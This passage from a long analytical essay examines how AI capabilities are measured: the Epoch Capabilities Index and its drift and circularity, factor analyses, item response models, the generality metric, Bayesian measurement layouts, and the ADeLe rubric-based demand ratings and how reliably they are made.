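Suppose benchmark A is at 130 on the scale and B is at 170. The first system is then at 150 and the second at about 160. Two more systems, X and Y, have each taken only one benchmark. X scored 50% on A, so it is at 130, and Y scored 50% on B, so it is at 170.

When the third system is added, plain averaging widens the gap between A and B from 40 to 46. If A stays at 130, B moves to 176. The first two systems took both benchmarks, so their estimates rise by half of the extra six points, to 153 and 163. An analyst who uses these two systems as anchors will shift everything down by 3 to put them back at 150 and 160. This puts X at 127 and Y at 173, so the gap between them has grown by 6 points even though neither has answered a new question.

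Anchoring therefore stops the whole scale from drifting and keeps its unit the same from one fit to the next, but it cannot stop two systems from moving relative to each other when new evidence changes the estimated parameters of the benchmarks that connect them. Requiring four informative scores makes these shifts smaller but does not eliminate them. The Rasch model avoids them in principle, because ability cancels when all benchmarks have the same slope. The ECI cannot avoid them this way, because it gives each benchmark its own slope and has only averages to work with.

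The anchors also do less to stabilize the scores of systems far above them. A system at 170 is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a new fit made the raw gap between the two anchors 10% smaller but left the raw gap between GPT-5 and the system unchanged, the system's score would rise from 170 to about 172.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that values "may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed". The published numbers are mostly consistent with this. Converted to the newer scale, the 2025 estimates are 139 or 141 for o1 and 146 or 147 for o3, depending on which release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet serves as the anchor. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed them at 142.7 and 147.1. These differences of at most four points over most of a year are small compared with the gains of leading systems, which had been about 14 points a year. But both systems fall between the anchors,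 where the scale is most secure.

Trends are steadier than single scores. Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times, each time leaving out a random part of the benchmarks. Across the refits, the estimated yearly gain of the leading systems had a median of 0.54 raw units, compared with 0.55 with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the reference benchmark also made little difference.

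The fitted scale also depends on how benchmarks are divided and how perfect scores are handled. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count twice, even though the questions and answers stayed the same. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and would prefer to fit individual questions, but for many benchmarks nobody has published results at that level. Perfect scores are clipped to a cut-off just below 100%, and Tim H (2026) reported that the results are sensitive to this choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, within two weeks of the new method's release. The cut-off could affect the results because the curve is so flat near the top. With a slope of 0.1, a score of 0.999 lies 69 points above a benchmark's difficulty, while a score of 0.99 lies only 46 points above it. The fit does not take positions directly from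 the curve in this way, but there are no data that show which cut-off is right.

More broadly, the critics argue that the scale is circular. Epoch's launch announcement describes systems as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks as more difficult if capable systems do badly on them. The ADeLe Team objects that the scale therefore depends on which systems and benchmarks are in the pool, and that both change every few months.

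Two things can validly be defined through each other, as in simultaneous equations, and the linking example has a good solution. But nothing outside the pool can correct the scale. If every developer began training on tasks like those in A, A would look easier relative to B, and no one could tell from the scores alone whether A's old or new place on the scale was wrong.

### Factor analysis and the number of abilities

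Factor analysis has the same dependence, which affects the number of abilities it finds as well as their sizes. It looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could explain the correlations between tests across a pool of test-takers. Principal component analysis is a similar method.

Three studies that applied these methods to language models found different numbers of dimensions. Burnell and colleagues (2023), cited by the ADeLe Team, found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić (2023) found a single general factor. Burnham (2025), using Epoch's data, found two components. The first was close to what the ECI measures. The second, which Burnham named "Claudiness", was a profile common among Anthropic's models, strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics.

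The ADeLe Team attributes the disagreement to changing pools of systems and to sets of benchmarks that were too narrow. Suppose four systems all score 95% on a reading test, and score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on a mathematics test. The reading scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with any other scores, and the analysis shows no reading factor even though all four systems read very well. If we add four older systems that each score 30% on reading and 10% on mathematics, the two tests correlate at 0.78 across the eight systems, and one general factor seems to explain both, although the original four haven't changed. An ability that every system lacks also disappears from the analysis, because scores on it don't vary either.

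The number of factors is thus the number of main ways in which the tested systems differ on the given tests, not the number of abilities they have. Psychologists face the same problem in principle, but the abilities of the human population change slowly, and test makers spent decades widening the range of tests. The ADeLe Team also calls it inconsistent to credit language models with one to three abilities while describing them as strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others. That objection is less convincing, because two components can account for most of the differences between systems even if some systems do far better or worse than expected on particular tasks.

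The ECI assumes a single dimension. Ho and colleagues say that this assumption is false and that they chose it for simplicity. The fitted curves still explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The prediction errors form a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models often did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and several did worse on GeoBench, which tests systems on images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

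Epoch AI's remedy is to publish separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, and later for cybersecurity, alongside the general one. In September 2026, it gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. According to Epoch AI, a mathematics score of 170 means that a system does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a system with a general score of 170. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked second overall but scored three points higher than GPT-6 Astra in software.

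*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, treats groups of people as test-takers alongside AI systems. No single ordering of difficulty fits both, because most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and score close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI systems show the opposite pattern. The Lab therefore fitted four abilities at once, which predicted held-out scores far better than fitting one.

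More dimensions need more data, though. Only 6% of the cells in the Lab's table had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Repeated runs of the same fit produced different axes until the Lab added the assumptions that expert groups are at least as good as less expert ones on every axis and that new releases in a family of AI models tend to improve on the old. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. On the Lab's axis of abstract reasoning, current systems were above the average person in six runs and below in the other four.

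One of the four axes consisted mainly of old question-answering benchmarks that nobody had run on any system released after mid-2024. People appeared to score higher than the best AI systems on this axis, but the Lab attributes this to the missing data. A fit gives every system a position on every axis, even if nobody has run the benchmarks that define the axis on that system.

### Capability has no natural unit

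Many uses of the index depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Judging whether progress is speeding up, for example, requires assuming that a step from 140 to 150 is as large as one from 150 to 160. Epoch says the absolute values are meaningless but the scale is linear, so in theory a 10-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on it.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay written with support from the research organisation Forethought, disputes this. It argues that the sizes of the gaps come from the choice of the logistic curve and not from the data. The climb from 88% to 98% covers nearly as much of the scale as the climb from 50% to 88% on a logistic curve, but about a quarter as much on a straight line. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores as well as the logistic curve, explaining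 86.8% of the variation against 86.4%. The data therefore give little reason to prefer one set of gap sizes to the other.

The choice of curve may not matter much in practice. The essay concedes that other reasonable curves would mainly change small differences between neighbouring systems and leave the broad picture the same. The essay also raises a more serious concern, that benchmark makers design tests to separate current systems, so the tests change along with the systems they measure.

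The number of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning rose sharply from 2024 onwards, at about the time developers introduced "reasoning models", which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Benchmarks from 2024 or later have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. If the general scale has shifted towards measuring what reasoning models do best, part of the apparent acceleration since 2024 could come from that shift.

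Ho and colleagues found that the yearly gain of the leading systems nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 raw units. However, their detection method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on simulated data that had none. Denain and Barry of Epoch later found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress. According to the essay, the fourth was WeirdML, a single benchmark with an unusually shallow slope, and the tilt would affect it least.

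That is consistent with the essay's explanation but doesn't prove it. Newer benchmarks may instead be better at separating systems. The fit would then account for their steeper slopes, and the acceleration would be real. One test would be to fit the index separately to older and newer benchmarks. The essay does not try this, on the grounds that even a real trend could disappear with so little data.

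Test makers in education face the same problem in vertical scaling, which puts tests for different school years on one scale of growth. Depending on the method, the same children seem to learn faster or slower as they grow older, and there is little evidence to show which is right. People's impressions of AI don't settle the question either. Ho and colleagues estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had found it less impressive. They suggested that the many releases in between had made the step less noticeable, or that the estimates for older systems were unreliable. The essay argues instead that the gap sizes were never facts about capability.

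Benchmarks with equal slopes would give the scale a constant unit of odds, as in the Rasch model. But the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly are not amounts of ability, just as they were not for Wright's law students. The essay's argument is stronger. The ECI supports claims about order and expected benchmark scores, and rough claims about which of two gaps is larger when the gaps differ greatly. Claims that progress has doubled in speed need support from other measures.

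### The index at the frontier

In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanies the model, Anthropic used its own version of the index to check whether its progress had sped up. That version covers about 300 systems, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few evaluations and few systems connect the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing its numbers with Epoch's.

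Anthropic reports in the card that most of the benchmarks were easier than Mythos Preview's level, and so few were close to it that its score had wide error bars. "The IRT is only as good as the underlying dataset", Anthropic writes, referring to item response theory. It was most uncertain about the selection of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to the new system's strengths. Progress seemed to have sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the analysts placed the break in the trend. Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards, but concluded from interviews and staff surveys, not from the index, that AI assistance had not doubled the pace of its progress.

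The ADeLe Team cites this card to support its complaint that the scale depends on the pool of systems. The concerns in the card, however, are mostly about benchmarks. Problems with benchmarks are harder to fix than a crowded or shifting pool, because a developer can add older systems to the data at any time but has to wait for someone to write harder tests. Anthropic calculated its error bars by refitting the scale 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars show how much the result depends on any few benchmarks, but they cannot reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share.

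## Inferring one system's abilities from features of the tasks

A scale fitted to a pool of AI systems has no outside check, because the difficulties and the abilities are estimated from the same results. Taking each item's difficulty from its own features, such as the number of steps in a sum or the size of a target, avoids this problem. One system's results are then enough to place it on the scale. Psychologists took the first step towards this method in the 1970s, though their aim was to learn what makes test items hard.

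### Difficulty as a sum of features

Gerhard Fischer's linear logistic test model of 1973 keeps the Rasch model but replaces each item's separate difficulty with a formula:

difficulty = constant + weight 1 × count 1 + weight 2 × count 2 + …

Each count is the number of times the item requires a particular mental operation, and each weight is the difficulty of that operation. Suppose each addition in a sum has a weight of 0.5, each carried digit has a weight of 1.2, and the constant is −2. A sum with three additions and no carrying then has a difficulty of −0.5, and two carried digits raise it to 1.9. The formula also gives a difficulty for sums that nobody has attempted, such as 1.2 for a sum with four additions and one carried digit.

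The weights still come from people's answers, so they describe what those people find hard. *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* (Loe, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes number series such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 by which of five operations they require, for example separating two interleaved sequences. The study estimated the weights from the answers of 570 people, and the formula explained 69% of the variation in the items' Rasch difficulties. Such weights may not carry over to a machine. Carrying a digit makes a sum harder for schoolchildren but not for a pocket calculator, so weights estimated from schoolchildren's answers would be little help in predicting which sums the calculator gets wrong.

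A decent fit can also arise by chance. *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model* (Baghaei and Hohensinn, 2017) replaced the experts' tables of operations for two English tests with random zeros and ones. The resulting difficulties still correlated with the Rasch difficulties at 0.50 to 0.55 on average, because five or six adjustable weights can partly match about 20 items whatever the weights stand for. The experts' table for the listening test reached 0.85, within the top 5% of the random results, while the one for the reading test reached 0.72 and just missed the top 5%. The number-series correlation of 0.83 is also weaker evidence than its 49 items would normally provide. The items came from 11 templates with only eight different combinations of operations, so five weights had to match just eight group averages.

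### Sample-free differences and sample-free values

In the Rasch model, only differences between values are independent of the sample, which Stenner (1994) calls "local objectivity" in *Specific objectivity*. A formula that predicts a task's difficulty from its features could bring general objectivity, where individual values are independent of the sample too. The Rasch unit, the logit, is also local because its size depends on how much randomness the answers contain, as Stenner (1997) explains in *Objectivity, Units of Measurement and Zeroes*. If a noisy room makes everyone's results more erratic, the same two people end up fewer logits apart.

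General objectivity does not require a theory. Stenner recalls that Edward Thorndike suggested in 1904 treating tests like a pan balance, with one item chosen as the standard ounce and everything measured against it. The scale then depends on keeping that item unchanged. This method would be especially fragile for AI, because an item becomes much easier once it enters the training data. A theory removes this dependence on a single item, as Hooke's law does for a spring balance. Stenner proposes checking an equation for item difficulty by having different item writers build tests from it and seeing whether a person gets the same value on each. He accepts that such values carry somewhat more error than the best local comparison.

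Freezing the weights of Fischer's model would make its scale only partly independent of the population. Later systems could not change the scale, but it would still depend on the people who supplied the weights.

### Capability and generality of one individual

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, start from a given measure of difficulty and compute two numbers from a single system's characteristic curve. The first, capability, is the area under the curve:

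capability = ∫ P(h) dh, from h = 0 upwards,

where P(h) is the share of items solved at difficulty h. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder has a capability of 2. On a smooth logistic curve that starts near 100%, the area is practically the same as the 50% point. The advantage of the area is that it also exists for jagged curves, which may cross 50% several times.

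The second number, generality, shows how close the curve is to a single downward step:

M = ∫ h × P(h) dh

spread = √(2M − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

The following three systems all have the same capability on items with difficulties from 0 to 4.

| Items solved | Capability | M | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All up to 2, none above | 2 | 2 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half at every difficulty | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
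| None up to 2, all above | 2 | 6 | 2.83 | 0.35 |

On a test with equally many items at each difficulty, all three would score 50%, but only the first is predictable from its capability. For a logistic curve, the spread is about 1.81 divided by the slope, so a steep curve and high generality are equivalent.

Low generality often means that a system does poorly on a whole kind of item. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on a task of continuing letter series. Two programs that relied on arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the people. They solved some hard series of that type but missed easy ones that followed other patterns.

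Neither number depends on other systems' results if the difficulty is intrinsic, meaning it comes from the item's properties or the resources needed to solve it. For the letter series, difficulty was roughly the length of the shortest program that produces the series, with a penalty for running time. Some later scales use the time a person needs. Difficulty can also be extrinsic, such as the share of other systems that fail the item, but then the numbers depend on the population again.

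An intrinsic measure of difficulty can fail to capture what makes a task hard. Ten rats had to tell a new odour from odours they had already met, and difficulty was measured by the number of odours to remember. Most of the rats' performance barely changed with that number, so memory load was not what made a trial hard for them. The choice of measure can also change which system ranks highest. Among 419 programs that classify iris flowers, a neural network had the highest capability when difficulty was the share of a flower's ten nearest neighbours that belong to another species, but a linear discriminant ranked first when difficulty was the flower's depth in a decision tree.

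Although the area is population-independent, guessing can also make it depend on how difficult the hardest items are. If a system solves everything up to difficulty 4 and guesses a quarter of the harder items correctly, its measured capability is 5 when the items stop at difficulty 8 and 6 when they stop at 12.

### Measurement layouts

A single difficulty value is not enough when an item requires several abilities. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) address this with measurement layouts in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. Hernández-Orallo (2021) had presented the idea in *Metrics and Measurement Methods*. A layout is a diagram with arrows from an item's features and a system's abilities to success or failure. Later methods that match ability profiles to rated demands developed from this approach.

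Burden and colleagues' first example is the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which programs move through a three-dimensional arena to reach a reward. They used 69 simple tasks and described each by the reward's distance (0 to 5.3), its smallness (0 to 1.9), and its direction from the program's starting position. The profile they estimated consisted of navigation ability, visual ability, a bias to the left or right, and a noise level.

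The next step is to write down how features and abilities produce success. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the logistic curve, the layout has

navigation = σ(navigation ability − distance × (1 + behind / 2) + bias × side)

vision = σ(visual ability − smallness)

P = (1 − noise) × navigation × vision + noise × constant

"Behind" is 0 if the reward is in front, 0.5 if it is to the side and 1 if it is behind. "Side" is −1 if the reward is on the left, 0 if it is in the centre and 1 if it is on the right. The constant is one minus the program's average success rate. Navigation and vision are multiplied because neither can replace the other. A program that cannot see the reward gains nothing from moving well.

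The entrant Juohmaru solved 54% of the tasks. Its estimated navigation ability was 2.50, its visual ability 0.92 and its noise level 0.26. For the largest reward, straight ahead at distance 1, these values give a navigation term of 82%, a vision term of 72% and a predicted success rate of 55%. At distance 4, the predicted success rate falls to 22%.

Burden and colleagues estimated each entrant's profile from its successes and failures using Bayes' rule. Their priors made each ability equally likely to lie anywhere in the range of the matching feature, and the noise level equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The prior for the bias was a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule weights every possible profile by its prior and by how probable it makes the observed results. A sampling program then draws profiles in proportion to these weights, and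 their mean and standard deviation give the estimate and its uncertainty. Each of the 68 entrants was analyzed separately, so removing one would leave the other 67 profiles unchanged.

Different items provide evidence about different abilities in the profile, and Burden and colleagues call combining this evidence triangulation. Suppose an item requires memory, navigation and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. The system has an independent 50% chance of having each ability. It succeeds 90% of the time if it has every ability an item requires, and 10% of the time otherwise. If it fails the item, the probability that it lacks object permanence rises only to 56%, since any of the three abilities could be missing. If it then passes one item that requires only memory and another that requires only navigation, that probability rises to 78%.

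### Real entrants and synthetic agents

The profiles differed even between entrants with similar scores. Cocel and Sparklemotion each solved 36% of the tasks, but Cocel's visual ability was 1.07 and Sparklemotion's was 0.59. This difference could be chance, since the error bars were about 0.5 on each. To test prediction, Burden and colleagues repeatedly held back a random fifth of the tasks. For entrants that had solved between 20% and 70% of the tasks, the layout predicted results on the held-back tasks better than the entrant's average success rate did.

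Nobody knew the entrants' true abilities, so the second test used 30 synthetic agents. Half of the research team generated the agents' results from rules, and the other half had to work out the agents' ability profiles without seeing those rules. The battery had 2,188 items on object permanence and related skills, such as crossing ramps and avoiding lava. The layout contained seven abilities.

The second half described about 75% of the agents correctly. It identified all the simple reference agents, such as one that passed every item, and most of the agents that had object permanence and one weakness. One such agent passed 95% of items without lava and 10% of items with it, and the layout identified lava as the problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error for object permanence was 0.28 across all agents and 0.13 for the 13 agents whose rules used only features in the layout. Leaving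 out a relevant feature therefore made estimates of object permanence less accurate, although the error for vision was larger among those 13 agents than overall.

The layout failed on two agents that Burden and colleagues call fraudsters, which had no object permanence and went to where they had last seen the reward. This rule works on every task except some adapted from experiments with chicks, and only 36 items in the battery were chick tasks that required object permanence. The second half of the team wrongly concluded that both agents had object permanence, and more items of the common types would not have corrected this error.

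Another agent could find hidden rewards only when they were under cups. The layout had no feature for the type of task, and the cup tasks were the only object-permanence tasks without platforms, so it attributed part of the agent's failure on the other tasks to platforms. Its predictions for withheld items were still almost perfect, with a mean squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.250 when the agent's average success rate was used as the prediction. The predictions were accurate despite the wrong explanation because the cup tasks among the withheld items also lacked platforms. Testing the agent on an item with both cups and a platform would have revealed the mistake.

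### Choices that remain with the modeller

With a fixed layout, the measurement is population-independent, but someone has to choose the layout, usually after watching other systems. Burden and colleagues took the features for the Animal-AI tasks from an earlier analysis of the same domain. They recommend adding a missing ability or bias when a layout explains a system's behaviour poorly. If a new system prompts such a revision, the profiles of all earlier systems can change.

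The links can limit what a profile can express. One synthetic agent passed every item, yet the layout's predictions for it were typically off by 15 percentage points. The published formulas suggest why. They cap visual ability at 6 and fix the slope at 1, so even an agent at the cap has only an 82% chance of seeing the smallest reward. This seems a better explanation than the prior, which Burden and colleagues blame, because a flat prior on the success rate would leave almost no doubt after about 1,750 successes and no failures.

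Links also determine whether one system's results can separate two abilities at all. Consider a system with abilities of 3 and 1, and another with abilities of 1 and 3. If the two margins add up inside one logistic curve, both systems have the success rate

σ(4 − demand 1 − demand 2)

on every item, and no amount of data will tell them apart. If each margin has its own curve and the results multiply, an item with demands of 3 and 0 separates them, with success rates of 37% and 11%. But if the two demands are equal on every item, the systems again become indistinguishable. The average of the two possible profiles is 2 and 2, which describes neither system.

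Such overlaps are common in test batteries not designed for this purpose. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied layouts to the Melting Pot contest, which tests how well AI agents cooperate. Some low-scoring entries appeared to have stronger cooperative abilities than higher-scoring ones. The paper recommends describing the demands of future tasks more fully and with less redundancy.

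When the data are uninformative, the estimates depend mostly on the prior. For most Animal-AI entrants, the standard deviation of the left–right bias fell only from 1 before the analysis to between 0.7 and 0.9 after it. The 69 tasks provided little information about bias, so the biases reported for individual entrants are weak evidence.

If a link includes an adjustable intercept, the zero point is arbitrary, as in the Rasch model, so it needs an anchor. Fixing the anchor in advance keeps each system's estimate independent of the other systems, but estimating it from the pooled results would make every profile depend on the pool again.

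When no physical quantity such as distance supplies the levels of demand, the modeller also has to choose them. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities, using items rated with written rubrics, as Zhou and colleagues did. Prunty and colleagues based the levels partly on intuition about what share of people would have the capability at each one.

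## Rating task demands with written rubrics

A measurement layout needs somebody to state what each item demands. Burden and colleagues did this for a few thousand items in a single domain, using physical features such as distance where they could. Most questions put to language models have no such features. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues proposed describing the demands in written rubrics and having a language model apply them. They called the result ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels", and *Nature* published the full version in April 2026. ADeLe rates 16,108 text questions on 18 scales, then estimates 18 abilities for an AI system from that system's answers alone.

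### The scales and their levels

Eleven of the scales cover general abilities:

- attention and scanning
- verbal comprehension
- verbal expression
- forming concepts and abstractions
- identifying relevant information
- critical thinking
- knowing what one knows
- understanding other minds
- logical reasoning
- quantitative reasoning
- spatial and physical reasoning

Another five cover knowledge of the natural sciences, the social sciences and humanities, the formal sciences (such as mathematics), the applied sciences and professions, and everyday life.

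The last two cover things that make an item harder without requiring more of any ability. Volume is the time a competent person would need. Ten simple additions marked all-or-nothing are much harder to get right than one, but the arithmetic is no more advanced. Atypicality is how unusual an item is, which matters because a system may have memorised common items from its training data. A nineteenth number, unguessability, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how far the format prevents lucky guesses. It helps predict success but doesn't correspond to any ability.

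Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 to "5+", which means 5 or above. The rubric describes every level in words and gives three examples. In the natural sciences, level 3 is knowledge usually acquired in high school, such as Newton's laws of motion or the ideal gas law. Level 5+ is knowledge from graduate study or beyond, such as the theoretical frameworks of string theory. Raters using this rubric should ignore any reasoning the item requires, so a hard puzzle about colliding trolleys stays at level 3 if the only physics it requires is Newton's laws.

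The same item can be rated high on one scale and low on another. One problem asks for the smallest number of pieces when a 2,019-sided polygon is cut along certain diagonals. Zhou and colleagues use it as an example of both the highest level of logical reasoning and level 1 of spatial reasoning. Its spatial rating is low because that rubric counts only what the least demanding solution requires.

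A level is supposed to mean the same thing on every scale, with about a tenth as many people able to meet the demand at each step up. So far this is only a rule of thumb.

### Choosing and rating the items

Zhou and colleagues collected benchmarks mainly from the 2024 proceedings of six AI conferences. They left out benchmarks on which systems like GPT-4 scored above 75%, tasks with long or multiple valid answers, and multiple-choice questions with fewer than four options. This left 20 benchmarks with 63 tasks. They took up to 500 items from each task, which gave them a first battery of 21,996 items.

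The team then cleaned the item set in three rounds. First, OpenAI's GPT-4o checked for wrong answer keys, subjective answers and ambiguous questions, and the team removed the 16% of items that got the worst mark on any of these. Next, the team removed another 0.9% that had no usable demand ratings. Finally, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both marked GPT-4o's answers to the remaining items. The team dropped the items on which the two models' marks did not clearly agree, about 12%, leaving 16,108 items.

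GPT-4o also did the rating. It received one rubric and one item at a time, reasoned step by step, and finished with a whole number from 0 to 5. It gave each of the 16,108 items 18 ratings, for a total of 289,944.

Ratings show what a benchmark requires before anyone runs a system on it. MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but the only demand that was both substantial and varied across its items was attention and scanning. Ratings can also explain results that seem to conflict. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and OlymMATH are both "reasoning" benchmarks, but a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K item demands levels 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, whereas the hard OlymMATH items demand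 about 4 and sometimes 5.

### From ratings to an ability

To estimate one ability of one system, an evaluator takes four steps:

1. Run the system on the battery and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. At each level of the chosen scale, keep only the items with no higher rating on any of the other 17 scales.
3. Calculate the share of these items the system solved at each level, and fit a logistic curve.
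4. Read off the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

Zhou and colleagues call the second step taking a "dominant" slice. If three items all have level 2 for identifying relevant information, and their highest ratings on any scale are 2, 3 and 5, only the first stays in the slice, because failures on the other two might well have a different cause. Ties are allowed, so an item with level 4 in both logic and natural science counts on both scales.

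In the third step, all levels with at least 100 items get equal weight, and levels with fewer get proportionally less. The fit also includes an imaginary point at level 20, with an assumed success rate of zero. That point carries half the total weight and matters most for systems that still do well at level 5.

The published abilities are areas under the curve, as in the earlier work by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. An area cannot be negative, which is an advantage for weak systems. An early language model may fail most items even at level 1, and its curve would then cross 50% below zero. Zhou and colleagues want zero to mean no ability, so a negative value would make no sense.

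Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and solved 62% of the items used to measure it. Of those items, 57 were at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5.

With 500 copies of every level-5 item, the test grows to more than 350,000 items, over 99% of them at level 5. Accuracy falls below 40% because it is now almost equal to the success rate at level 5. The ability stays at 4.3 because the copies don't change the share of items solved at any level or give level 5 more weight than the other well-filled levels.

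Copies are the easiest case for the method, though. If someone instead added 699 new questions from the frontier of physics, these would also be rated level 5, because the scale has no higher level. The model would presumably solve fewer of them than of the existing level-5 items, so its success rate at level 5 would fall, and its estimated ability with it. The estimate is robust to the number of items at each level as long as the items within a level are about equally hard.

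Zhou and colleagues repeated the procedure for all 18 scales to produce an ability profile for each of 15 language models. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason at length were clearly better at logic, mathematics, finding relevant information and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds. Each model's profile does not depend on the other models' results.

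### How well the raters agree

The scales depend on the ratings, so Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with people's. They sampled 50 items for each scale, with at least three at every level. Five of the paper's authors rated the items, with three of them rating each item independently. If their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the item until they agreed. Otherwise, they used the majority rating.

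The paper measures agreement with an index called r_WG:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance expected from random ratings)

Identical ratings give 1, and ratings spread as widely as random ones give 0. Researchers usually regard anything above 0.7 as good agreement.

| Comparison | Average over 18 scales | Lowest scale |
|---|---|---|
| People with each other, before discussion | 0.83 | 0.70 (social sciences and humanities) |
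| Human consensus with GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.75 (applied sciences) |
| Human consensus with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.67 (formal sciences) |
| Human consensus with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.54 (formal sciences) |
| GPT-4o with itself, after reordering the answer options | 0.92 | 0.74 (everyday knowledge) |

These numbers overstate how well the raters agree. Random ratings on six levels have a variance of 35/12, or about 2.9. Two raters who are one level apart have a variance of 0.5, which gives an index of 1 − 0.5/2.9 = 0.83. GPT-4o could therefore differ from the human consensus by one level on four items out of five and still score 0.86. The index is also inflated on scales where most items have the same level. If 80% of items were at level 1 and the rest at level 2, a rater who answered "1" every time would score 0.97.

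The comparison shows that GPT-4o rarely makes wild errors, but the higher figure of 0.86 against 0.83 does not show that it rates better than a person, because a consensus is less erratic than the individual ratings behind it. The human raters helped write the paper, so they presumably knew better than most people what the rubrics meant. They still reported misread terms, gaps in their knowledge of hard subjects, cultural differences and some ratings they could not explain afterwards. Rating 50 items on one scale took each of them 30 to 60 minutes, so people could not realistically have produced all 289,944 ratings.

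The last row of the table is a useful check, because reordering the options of a multiple-choice question should not change its demands. GPT-4o would get an index of 0.92 if about half of its ratings moved by one level.

### Do the ratings track difficulty?

Raters can agree and still be wrong about what makes an item hard for an AI system. The systems' results test the ratings more directly. On 17 of the 18 scales, success in the dominant slices fell as the rated level rose, and on 14 of those the rank correlation was stronger than −0.25. The exception was spatial reasoning, for which the battery has few suitable items.

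Zhou and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, and used that single rating to predict which questions each system would solve. The area under the ROC curve averaged 0.73, or 0.70 when the rating used a written definition of general difficulty. The demand ratings and unguessability together reached 0.84. Although part of that advantage comes from having 19 numbers instead of one, the comparison suggests that a language model's overall rating of difficulty is informative but misses a good deal that the separate demand ratings capture.

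GPT-4o rated the tasks and was also one of the 15 systems tested. Its successes were the easiest to predict of any system's, which could be because it gave low ratings to tasks it could do easily. But its successes were still the easiest to predict when DeepSeek-V3 rated the tasks instead, so self-rating is probably not the reason.

In a related check with less reassuring results, Zhou and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o tends to fail the items on which its ratings departed from the human consensus. The average correlation was −0.06, and they concluded that there is little or no association. But correlations on individual scales ranged from −0.35 to +0.38. With 50 items per scale, about one of the 18 correlations would be expected to fall outside ±0.28 by chance, but five did.

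### What rating errors do to an ability

Random rating errors flatten the curve of success rate against level. For example, a system might solve 90% of items at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 10% at level 5. The rater might put a quarter of the items at each level one level too high and another quarter one level too low. If all levels have equally many items, the system will then solve about 82% of the items rated 3, 50% of those rated 4 and 18% of those rated 5. It will look less consistent than it is, but its measured ability will still be 4.

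Rating errors also shift the estimated ability when the levels have unequal numbers of items. Suppose the battery has 100 items at level 3, 200 at level 4 and 300 at level 5. The items rated 4 will then include 25 that belong at level 3 and 75 that belong at level 5, so the system will solve only 40% of them and its estimated ability will drop below 4. Rating errors place more items from a crowded level into the levels next to it, which makes the estimate depend on the mix of items when it should not. More accurate ratings reduce this dependence.

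Rating errors in one direction shift the whole scale. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of ratings for each item's largest demand shows some sign of such errors. GPT-4o placed several items two or more levels above the human consensus and none two or more levels below it. One of those it placed higher was a question about the results of fertilisation. GPT-4o gave it level 4 for applied science, while people gave it level 0, presumably because they regarded it as pure biology.

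Selecting dominant items may well make this worse. The slice for a scale contains items on which that scale has the highest rating, and a demand is more likely to be rated highest if GPT-4o has overrated it. Items labelled level 4 would then tend to be easier than a true level 4, and every system's estimated ability would be somewhat too high. This would have little effect on comparisons between systems, because they all face the same labels, but anyone who reads an ability of 4 as "undergraduate level" would overestimate the system.

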